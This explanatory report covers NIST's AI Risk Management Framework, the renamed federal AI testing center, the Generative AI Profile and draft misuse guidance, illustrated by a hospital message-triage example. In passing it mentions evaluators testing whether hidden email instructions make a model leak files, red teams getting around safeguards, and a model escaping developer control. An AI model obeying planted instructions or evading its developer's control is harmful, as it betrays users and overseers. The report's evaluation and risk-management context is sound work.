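# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the Capacity of Standards Bodies to Evaluate Frontier AI

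## What NIST is and what a standards body does

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff calibrate instruments, sell reference materials, run tests and write technical guidance, and a growing share of that work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Later that year it gained a small unit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The unit has had three names in three years, so this report calls it "the Center" throughout.

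### A measurement agency, not a regulator

Congress set up NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It took its present name in 1988, when, according to IEEE's *NIST*, its mandate grew to include developing technology and passing it on to industry. Most people rely on the agency's work without noticing. *About Us*, a page from an old government standards website, mentions cash machines, atomic clocks, mammograms and semiconductors.

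NIST is a "non-regulatory" agency, so it cannot license products, fine companies or ban sales, and ignoring a NIST publication is not in itself illegal. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made NIST the coordinator between federal and private-sector work on technical standards, but according to *U.S. Standards System*, it has no control over what other agencies do about standards.

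The Associated Press drew a useful comparison with cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data, and then sets safety standards for manufacturers. NIST can run something like the crash test on an AI model, but it has no power to impose safety standards on developers.

The Center often needs a developer's cooperation to test a model, because it gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. It can test open-weight models without permission, since anyone can download their files. Several of its published assessments cover Chinese open-weight models. NIST lists an April 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the Center later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June.

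### Four kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different legal weight. It helps to ask who wrote the document and what happens to a company that ignores it.

| Document | Who writes it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework, such as the AI RMF | NIST staff, after public comment | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the framework |
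| Consensus standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of experts under a standards body, whose members vote on the text | No legal penalty, but the company cannot claim to conform, and a customer may insist on it |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | The company must show in some other way that it complies with the law |
| Regulation | A public authority with the legal power to bind | Fines, corrective orders or a ban from the market |

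The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are nongovernmental bodies. Their members are national standards organizations, which send experts, many of them employees of companies with a stake in the result. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organization should manage its use and development of AI, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it conforms. The AI RMF has no such certification. NIST consulted widely on it, and the *AI Risk Management Framework* describes itself as a "consensus resource", but NIST's staff decided the final text after reading the comments, and nobody outside the agency had a vote.

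It has become easier for a NIST document to develop into a consensus standard. Congress requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards, and the agency has started to write "zero drafts," early texts that it puts out for comment and then submits to standards bodies. In a March 2026 briefing to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) reported outlines for two of them, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a task group of the agency's AI Consortium, which brings in outside organizations, also works on the testing draft. The standards body decides what happens to a draft after NIST submits it.

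Harmonised standards exist because European Union product laws tend to state a goal and leave the technical detail to others. The Commission asks European standards bodies (CEN and CENELEC, for the AI Act) to fill in that detail. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Following the standard is optional, but a company that uses another method must prove that the method satisfies the law, which can be expensive enough to make the alternative largely impractical.

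A NIST framework carries no such presumption by itself, but lawmakers can attach one, or some other consequence. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes US state statutes that refer companies to the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The table therefore gives only each document's default status, and what a company risks by ignoring the AI RMF depends on where it does business.

### Where the AI Risk Management Framework came from

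Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and is now codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The act gave NIST two years to work with public and private organizations on a framework for trustworthy AI. Congress asked for common definitions of properties such as safety, privacy, robustness and explainability, for methods of assessing trustworthiness and reducing risk, and for case studies. It specified that the framework be voluntary, so NIST could not make it binding, and it barred NIST from requiring any specific technology product. NIST spent about 18 months on drafts and consultation and, by its own count, received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations. It published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a few weeks past the two-year mark, with four core functions (govern, map, measure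 and manage). In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A revision was under way in 2026.

### Writing guidance and testing a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose the label within months as better ones come out. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might check whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether a hidden instruction in an email can make it leak a user's files.

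Guidance on risk management deals with an organization's procedures. If a hospital buys a system that reads X-rays, the AI RMF can help its managers decide who is responsible for the system's errors, which patients it might serve badly and when to switch it off. They can do this without knowing whether the underlying model could help somebody make a nerve agent. An evaluation might answer that question for one version of one model, but the managers would learn nothing from it about their own procedures. A developer could follow the AI RMF carefully and still build a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

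NIST's guidance on managing risk comes mainly from the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of the agency's long-standing research laboratories. The AI RMF is still on ITL's part of the NIST website. Tabassi, an associate director of the laboratory, testified to Congress on AI risk management in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*.

The Center is mainly responsible for testing particular frontier models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements it describes,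 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow tests before and after a model's release. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. When a model refuses every dangerous request, evaluators learn little about what it could do if somebody got around the refusals.

This division of labor is only approximate, because the Center also writes guidance. NIST's March briefing credits it with draft guidelines on automated evaluations, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft on 24 November. (An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, and "SI" is a new official term for AI.) But these documents explain how to test a model, while the AI RMF explains how to run an organization that has one.

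ITL tests AI systems. Its GenAI program evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, and its ARIA program studies the risks and effects of AI in use. In July 2026, NIST added another testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models on exclusive data in selected areas. Developers cannot train a model on the answers if they cannot see the test data beforehand.

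Officials have disagreed about whether the Center should put evaluating models or developing standards first. At a January 2026 House hearing reported by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte called the Center's model evaluations essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same hearing that the Center should concentrate on what NIST does well, by which he meant standards. Drafting standards mostly takes experts and time, but testing frontier models also requires a lot of computing power, early access to the models, and staff who could earn far more at the companies they examine.

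### The Center's three names

The Biden administration created the Center as the US AI Safety Institute. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates the announcement to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The institute was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no power to issue regulations, so it is unclear which ones he meant. Other officials said, more mildly, that the new name reflected a shift toward innovation and standard-setting. At the January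 hearing, Obernolte said the Center had kept many of the same functions under both administrations.

The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The name matches the wording of Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. The order directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had suggested the change a week earlier at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The official reason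 is that the old term understates what current systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributes the order to a wish to improve AI's poor standing with the public.

The order changes terminology without changing the law. It gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence". Agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. The president's science and technology assistant had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

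The federal term can easily mislead a newcomer. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, while the federal term covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations, arguably including a spam filter. Agencies have adopted the new term. NIST changed its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), within a day of the order. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November. The AI RMF has kept its old name, so NIST's current publications use both terms for the same technology.

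The Center's duties have changed little despite its new name. The six tasks listed on its website in November 2026 match the Commerce Department's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other edit is that "NIST staff" replaces ITL, which the 2025 list twice named as the Center's partner in work on standards. It is unclear whether the Center and ITL now work together differently.

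A cabinet secretary could rename the Center by announcement because, unlike the AI RMF, it did not rest on an act of Congress. On 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, which NIST lists among the sources of its earlier work on generative AI and testing. He could not rescind the mandate for the AI RMF in the same way, because it was set by statute. At the January 2026 hearing, Obernolte announced a bill to give the Center a basis in statute too, arguing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency."

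The Center formally remains part of NIST. The Commerce Department said so in June 2025, and in November 2026 the head of NIST was also the Center's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had by then asked the Center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

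## What the AI Risk Management Framework asks an organization to do

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a 42-page document in two parts. The first explains what NIST means by risk and by a trustworthy system. The second contains the Core, a list of 72 outcomes an organization can aim for when managing AI risk. NIST wrote the same list for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, from a company that trains frontier models to a dentist who buys a booking chatbot.

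A hypothetical example makes the list more concrete. A hospital wants software that labels each message patients send through its website as urgent or routine. Nurses answer urgent messages within an hour and routine ones within two working days.

### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Those consequences can be good or bad, although most of the document is about harm. NIST's *Govern*, a page of the online companion called the Playbook, turns the definition into a rough formula, "risk ≈ impact x likelihood". By that formula, a 1% chance of losing $1 million scores the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company might reasonably fear the first much more because it could go bankrupt. NIST lets organizations account for this by combining the two factors by judgment instead of multiplying them.

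Harm can fall on people, organizations or ecosystems, which include the environment and the planet. In the hospital's case, a patient with chest pain might wait two days for an answer, and the hospital might then lose a lawsuit. Running the software also uses electricity, which causes a small environmental harm. According to NIST, a system may also affect people who never use it, such as a patient whose daughter writes the message.

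NIST then names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | What the hospital might check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions | How many urgent messages the software labels routine |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | How long a patient waits after a wrong label |
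| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorized users and recovers from attacks and surprises | Whether sorting can continue if the software fails |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and about who made which decisions | Whether patients know that software sorts their messages |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Whether a nurse can see why a message got its label |
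| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects confidentiality and people's control over their information | Whether the software's vendor keeps the messages |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organization deals with harmful bias and discrimination | Whether the software makes more errors for some groups of patients |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. If the software cannot tell urgent messages from routine ones, its privacy protections don't matter much.

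NIST acknowledges that improving one characteristic can make another worse. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Privacy techniques can lower accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. If the hospital removes patients' ages from messages before the software reads them, it protects their privacy, but the software loses information that is very important for judging chest pain. The hospital also can no longer check whether the software makes more mistakes with older patients.

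NIST wants organizations to settle such conflicts openly and justify their decisions, but it offers no rule for settling them. It writes that analyses can reveal a trade-off but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". So two hospitals could both follow the framework and make opposite decisions about patients' ages.

### The Core and the Playbook

NIST divides the Core into four functions. Each function has several categories, and each category has subcategories that describe individual results.

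| Function | The question behind it | Categories | Subcategories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Who is responsible for AI risk, and under what rules? | 6 | 19 |
| Map | What is the system for, and whom could it affect? | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | How well does the system work, and how does it fail? | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | What will the organization do about the risks? | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

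The subcategories describe outcomes but not how to achieve them. Govern 1.6 begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and Map 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Some are more demanding, such as Measure 2.6, under which the organization has to demonstrate that its system is safe and "can fail safely". But none of the 72 subcategories sets a numerical limit or prescribes a test.

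The Playbook adds some detail to each subcategory, with a short explanation, suggested actions, questions the organization can answer in writing, and a reading list. For the inventory in Govern 1.6, NIST explains that an organization should be able to look up when it last refreshed a model, or how many models it has in use. It suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory. If listing every system is too much work, the organization should at least list the high-risk ones.

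NIST does not intend the Playbook as a checklist, and organizations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. They can likewise apply all 72 of the Core's subcategories or only a few. It is therefore hard to fail the AI RMF, and a company's statement that it "uses" the framework means little unless the company lists the parts it applied.

NIST expects most organizations to set up Govern first, then start on Map and continue to Measure or Manage. It also expects them to keep repeating the process, because systems and the ways people use them change.

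### Govern

Govern applies to the whole organization, while the other three functions can be carried out separately for each system. The organization starts from the laws that apply, its goals and its existing rules for handling other risks, then writes policies, assigns clear roles and responsibilities, and trains its staff. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so they cannot leave those decisions entirely to the technical team. The organization should also have an inventory of its AI systems and plans for handling incidents and retiring systems safely.

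The hospital makes its chief nursing officer responsible for the message software and enters the software in its inventory. Its lawyers list the privacy and discrimination laws that apply. Because the hospital is buying the software, the sixth category, which covers products and data from other companies, also applies. The hospital writes a fallback plan under Govern 6.2 for staff to sort the messages by hand if the vendor's service goes down.

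The hospital also needs a way to decide which systems deserve the most attention. The Playbook suggests giving each system a risk score and placing it on a common scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green. NIST doesn't define what counts as red, so the hospital makes its own rule that any system affecting how fast a patient gets care is red.

An organization can write policies and not follow them. NIST concedes that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management needs. It says these depend on commitment from senior leaders.

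### Map

In Map, the organization applies its general policies to one system in one setting. It documents the system's purpose, users, expected benefits and costs, knowledge limits, and third-party components. It then lists the likely good and bad effects on people and estimates the size and probability of each. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, summarizes this as documenting every step of an AI system's development.

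NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page for this function, warns that even highly accurate systems can cause harm. If patients learn that the hospital's software gets urgent messages answered within an hour, some may write to the hospital when they should call an ambulance. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal this risk, so someone also has to consider how patients will behave.

The hospital first describes how it handles messages now. It receives 1,000 a day, of which 20 are urgent. A fifth of all messages, and a fifth of the urgent ones, are in Spanish. Staff sort everything by hand, and a review of old records shows that they label 8% of the urgent messages in each language as routine. The hospital's doctors estimate that one in 50 of these mistakes leads to serious harm. At these rates, without any software, staff miss 584 of 7,300 urgent messages a year, and about 12 patients are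 seriously harmed.

Those 12 patients are the "human baseline". NIST considers some baseline necessary when AI takes over or supports human work, but warns that it is hard to construct because people and AI systems do tasks differently. Without one, the hospital's managers would compare the software with a perfect sorter and reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than their own staff.

The record from Map should give the organization enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The hospital has found a serious problem in its current practice and a plausible way to reduce it, so it decides to test the software. It passes two risks on to Measure: the software may label urgent messages routine, and it may raise so many false alarms that nurses cannot keep up.

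### Measure

The organization then chooses measurements for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. NIST recommends testing a system before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under Measure 1.3, assessments should involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The organization records its test data, methods and results, along with any risks it could not measure or chose not to measure.

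The hospital takes 5,000 old messages and has two nurses agree on the right label for each. They judge 100 to be urgent. The software labels five of those routine, a miss rate of 5%. It also labels 490 of the 4,900 routine messages urgent, which means about 98 false alarms a day. The nurses think they can handle that many. If the software performs this well in use, each year it will miss 365 urgent messages and about seven patients will suffer serious harm, compared with 12 now.

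The overall rate does not show how the software's performance differs by language. The software missed two of the 80 urgent messages in English (2.5%) and three of the 20 in Spanish (15%). Staff miss 8% in each language. Patients as a whole would be safer with the software, but Spanish-speaking patients would be in more danger than they are today. Under Measure 2.11, the hospital evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. NIST also suggests breaking down accuracy figures by segments of the data.

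The test is also too small for the hospital to be confident that the software is better than the staff. With five misses in 100, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 2% to 11%, which includes the staff's 8%. For Spanish messages the interval runs from about 3% to 38%. NIST asks for "associated measures of uncertainty", which would alert the managers to this problem, but it doesn't say how much uncertainty is too much or how many messages to test. A statistician could calculate the number of messages, but only after the managers had decided how sure they wanted to be.

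Even a large test on old messages might mislead. NIST cautions that results from a controlled setting can differ from those in actual use, and that people can game a measurement or rely on it for purposes it wasn't meant to serve.

The hospital at least knows what to count, but NIST acknowledges a lack of agreement on robust ways to measure AI risk. It also notes in an appendix that failures are particularly hard to predict for the "emergent properties" of large pre-trained models, meaning abilities or behavior that nobody designed. Under Measure 3.2, an organization need only consider ways of tracking a risk that existing techniques cannot properly assess. This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to know whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because the framework provides a place to record the answer but not a method for finding it.

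### Manage

In the Manage function, the organization uses the test results to rank the risks it has listed. It then decides whether to reduce each risk, transfer it to someone else (through insurance, for example), avoid it by giving up the activity, or accept it. Under Manage 1.1, it also decides whether the project should proceed. Under Manage 2.1, it considers alternatives that use no AI.

Suppose the hospital runs a much larger test, which confirms the miss rates from the first one. It then compares three options.

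| Option | Urgent messages missed per year | Patients seriously harmed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff sort all messages | 584 | About 12 |
| Software sorts all messages | 365 | About 7 |
| Software sorts English messages and staff sort Spanish ones | 263 | About 5 |

The hospital chooses the third option, which reduces the largest risk it found, and accepts the risk that remains. No group is worse off, but only English-speaking patients benefit. Their urgent messages are now missed 2.5% of the time, while the rate for Spanish speakers stays at 8%. Some people would call that unfair, and others a good first step. The hospital has to write down its reasoning, but the framework gives little more guidance on whether the choice is fair.

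Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization has acted. Under Manage 1.4, the hospital documents it for the people who will use the system. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for this function, suggests telling them about known limitations and the requirements for safe operation. The hospital puts a notice above the message box telling patients that software sorts some messages and that they should call an ambulance in an emergency.

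The next step is monitoring. The Playbook warns of "drift", a change in a system's performance after deployment. For instance, patients might start describing their symptoms differently, or a new illness might appear. The hospital asks a nurse to reread 200 randomly chosen English messages a week that the software labelled routine. Only about one in 1,760 of those messages is urgent, so the nurse will find a mistake roughly once every nine weeks. The miss rate could double without the hospital noticing for months. The hospital would learn more by also reviewing every case in which a patient sent a message and then went to the emergency department. An organization could easily satisfy the wording of the monitoring subcategories with a check as weak as the nurse's.

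Finally, Manage 2.4 requires that someone have the responsibility and the means to switch the system off if it stops performing as intended. The hospital gives that power to the chief nursing officer. It also uses what it learns from monitoring to update its work under the earlier functions. If a new kind of message appears, the hospital revises the map and runs a new test, and a serious incident might lead it to rewrite its policies.

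### How much risk to accept

Under the hospital's plan, about five patients a year would still be seriously harmed, and the managers cannot use the AI RMF to determine whether that is acceptable. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST advises organizations to look first to laws, regulators and the established guidelines of their industry or profession. Where those don't set a tolerance, the organization "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for itself.

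Other parts of the Core depend on the risk tolerance an organization sets for itself. Under Measure 2.6, a system's remaining risk must not exceed that tolerance. A hospital that tolerates ten serious harms a year could therefore approve software that a hospital tolerating two would have to reject, even if their patients were identical. Under Measure 1.3, organizations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organization that tolerates more risk may need to consult fewer people.

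There are good reasons for leaving the decision open. One limit could hardly suit both a hospital and a company that recommends films. Because its patients wait longer, an understaffed rural hospital might accept a tool that a better-staffed one would reject. NIST is also not a regulator, and a number it published could come to function as a legal limit that no legislature had voted on. In comments on the framework's second draft, UC Berkeley agreed with NIST that the document could help organizations prioritize risks without prescribing a risk tolerance.

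NIST's definition concerns the organization's readiness to bear risk, but much of the risk falls on other people. If the hospital sets its tolerance too high, a patient may die, while the hospital may only have to pay damages. The mismatch is worse for the developer of a frontier model. A model that helped a criminal attack a power grid would harm people who had never heard of the developer and had not agreed to its risk tolerance. The developer also earns money by releasing the model, so it has a reason to consider a high tolerance "reasonable".

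NIST does describe one situation in which an organization should stop. If a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed." Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks. Read literally, this applies to development as well as release, so a developer who believed that its next model carried a catastrophic risk would have to pause. But NIST sets no probability at which a catastrophic risk counts as present, and the developer judges when it has managed the risk sufficiently. The developer can also ignore the passage, since the framework is voluntary.

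NIST also admits that a risk management framework may not work in some contexts until people agree on how to set risk tolerances. It gives no examples, but frontier AI seems likely to be one, because people disagree about both how likely the worst outcomes are and how much risk of them anyone should be allowed to take.

### The revision ordered in 2025

The AI Action Plan's order, which NIST's *Executive Summary* summarizes, covers misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change. Version 1.0 of the framework contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". It comes closest to climate change in Measure 2.12, under which organizations assess the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, and in scattered mentions of "the planet". The third category of Govern, however, gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility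 processes", Map 1.2 calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity, and an appendix includes DEI experts among the people who may help design a system.

A literal edit would therefore be short, but a broad one could go much further because NIST describes fairness, one of its seven characteristics, as including "concerns for equality and equity". How much the revision matters depends mostly on which edit NIST makes.

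Supporters of the removals can argue that a measurement agency should stay out of political disputes. Calling something misinformation requires deciding what is true, and a government document that encourages companies to suppress false claims could encourage censorship. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar complaint about censorship when he renamed the Center in June 2025. The makeup of a company's workforce is also separate from whether its product works. NIST notes in the Playbook that some methods of reducing bias use demographic information and may conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. As for the environment, a hospital that rents software has almost no influence over the power plant that supplies the vendor's computers.

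Opponents can reply that the harms exist whether or not the framework names them. A chatbot that gives patients false medical information is unreliable, whatever one thinks of political speech. NIST justifies diverse teams partly on the practical ground that people with different backgrounds notice different problems. A Spanish-speaking nurse on the hospital's team might have asked about Spanish messages before anyone ran a test. Large AI developers, unlike hospitals, make decisions that affect how much energy their models use. Opponents can also object to the procedure, because NIST spent 18 months building agreement on the text. If each new administration can order the removal of ideas it dislikes, companies may stop treating the framework as a neutral reference.

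The objection about procedure seems the more serious one if NIST keeps its edits narrow. The hospital could still compare error rates by language under Measure 2.11, which mentions neither diversity nor inclusion. If NIST also removed the fairness characteristic, the hospital would lose its clearest prompt to make that comparison. That removal would be harder to defend legally, because the 2020 act that ordered the framework includes fairness and bias among the properties NIST must define.

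Industry has mainly asked for stability. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials, asking the department to keep the framework's "core structure and functions" while making "targeted modifications". They valued the framework as a common language and pointed out that companies had invested heavily in implementing it. In the passages the journal quotes, the associations take no position on the three removals.

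Under the rules in NIST's official copy of the framework, the revision would be numbered 1.1 if it is minor and 2.0 only if it is major. NIST also promised a review, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028 at the latest.

There was no sign of a published revision of the AI RMF by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text remains the current version, with its references to diversity and the environment intact. Some websites describe a published "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's own pages contradict them. On 31 August 2026, its Playbook page still carried a notice that the AI RMF "is being updated" and that the Playbook would follow once the revision was done. The revision has apparently delayed the Playbook, which NIST had planned to update about twice a year. I.S. Partners, a compliance firm with a commercial interest in new versions, also acknowledges that NIST has not formally released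 a document called "AI RMF 2.0". NIST has meanwhile continued to issue companion documents, including an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure.

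## How the framework has been extended to generative and frontier models

NIST drafted most of the AI RMF before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it two months after the release. It has not changed the framework's 72 subcategories since then, but has written further documents to supplement them. Some apply to any *generative* model, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, and others are aimed at developers of frontier models.

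### How a profile works

A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular setting, use or technology. Its writer selects the framework's subcategories that matter for the case and adds detail. For example, the hospital with the message software could write its own profile. Under Map 1.5, an organization determines its risk tolerance, and the hospital's profile might set a limit of 300 missed urgent messages a year.

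NIST calls a profile "cross-sectoral" if it covers a technology or activity that many industries share. Such a profile has to stay fairly general, because a hospital and a film studio may both use it. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

### The Generative AI Profile

President Biden ordered a profile for generative AI in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later rescinded. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

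| Risk | What NIST means by it |
| --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement or advice on self-harm and crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal information |
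| Environmental impacts | Harm from the computing needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it without good reason or becoming attached to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns |
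| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults made without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other companies that nobody vetted properly |

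NIST doesn't rank the twelve risks in its Generative AI Profile. Making up false information, such as a court case, gets one entry, and so does helping someone make a weapon such as a nerve agent. Organizations have to decide for themselves how much attention each risk deserves.

NIST also limited the list to risks for which it had evidence in 2024. It left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems, although it said that later updates could add some. None of the twelve entries, for example, covers a model that escapes its developer's control. The omission matters to frontier developers because their next model is likely to be one of those more advanced systems.

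Most of the document is tables of suggested actions, more than 200 of them according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each action has a code that shows its place in the framework. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. Below each table, it lists the kinds of work involved, such as development or deployment.

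The coverage is uneven because NIST's public working group concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracking where a piece of content came from). Many subcategories have no actions, while provenance appears in unexpected ones. For example, the first three actions under Measure 1.1, where organizations choose how to measure their most significant risks, all concern provenance.

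### From weapons information to a decision

In the Profile's CBRN entry, NIST describes one of the gravest risks of frontier models mostly as a future possibility. Much of the dangerous knowledge is already public, but a language model could help somebody without scientific training understand it. NIST cites research in which models helped little more than a search engine with planning a biological attack. It adds that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment, and that specialized tools trained on scientific data may help more with design than chatbots do.

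That research covered models available by 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. NIST limited the finding to the models of the time. *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a forum post about the Profile's April 2024 draft, objected that the RAND study NIST relied on for this entry applied only to models that users reach through a developer's interface. A developer can block requests or close accounts on its own interface, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the model's files.

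A developer following the CBRN actions for a new model would write a test plan and a policy for responding to the results before development starts (GV-1.3-003). It would set rules for its training data that take account of dangerous CBRN information (MP-4.1-005), bring in national security professionals (GV-2.1-004), and arrange independent evaluations proportionate to the risk (GV-3.2-001). It would also set minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision on release (GV-1.3-002) and make a plan to halt if the risk turns out to be unacceptable (GV-1.3-007).

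This sequence is sensible, and it would leave a developer better prepared than starting tests the week before release, but NIST gives no value for the threshold. Suppose 100 novices plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine and 100 others plan it with the model. Twenty succeed with the search engine and 35 with the model. A developer that had set its threshold at 30 would have to hold the model back, while one that had set it at 50 could release it, and both would have followed GV-1.3-002.

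NIST doesn't prescribe the experiment either. A developer could replace it with a much cheaper and much less informative multiple-choice quiz and still have a test plan. The plan to halt likewise depends on the developer's own risk tolerance.

### The draft guidance on misuse

The Center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, wrote more specific guidance for developers, NIST AI 800-1. It published the first draft in July 2024 and the second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. A *dual-use foundation model* is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that is very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them.

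The draft sets seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, reduce that risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did this. Under each objective, NIST suggests practices and gives examples of records that would show whether a developer had followed them.

The developer starts by writing a "threat profile" before training the model. It describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that might result. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes a violent group with some money, an individual with a doctorate or similar expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little money or expertise. A model that explains basic laboratory technique might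 greatly help the lone actor but be useless to the person with the doctorate.

The developer then estimates the *marginal* risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what people could already do with other tools, based on what has happened with similar models already in use. Later it tests the new model's abilities and has a team try to get around the safeguards. NIST also suggests a "margin of safety" between the risk the developer estimates before release and the real-world risk it expects afterwards. This allows for attackers learning new ways to misuse the model and get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

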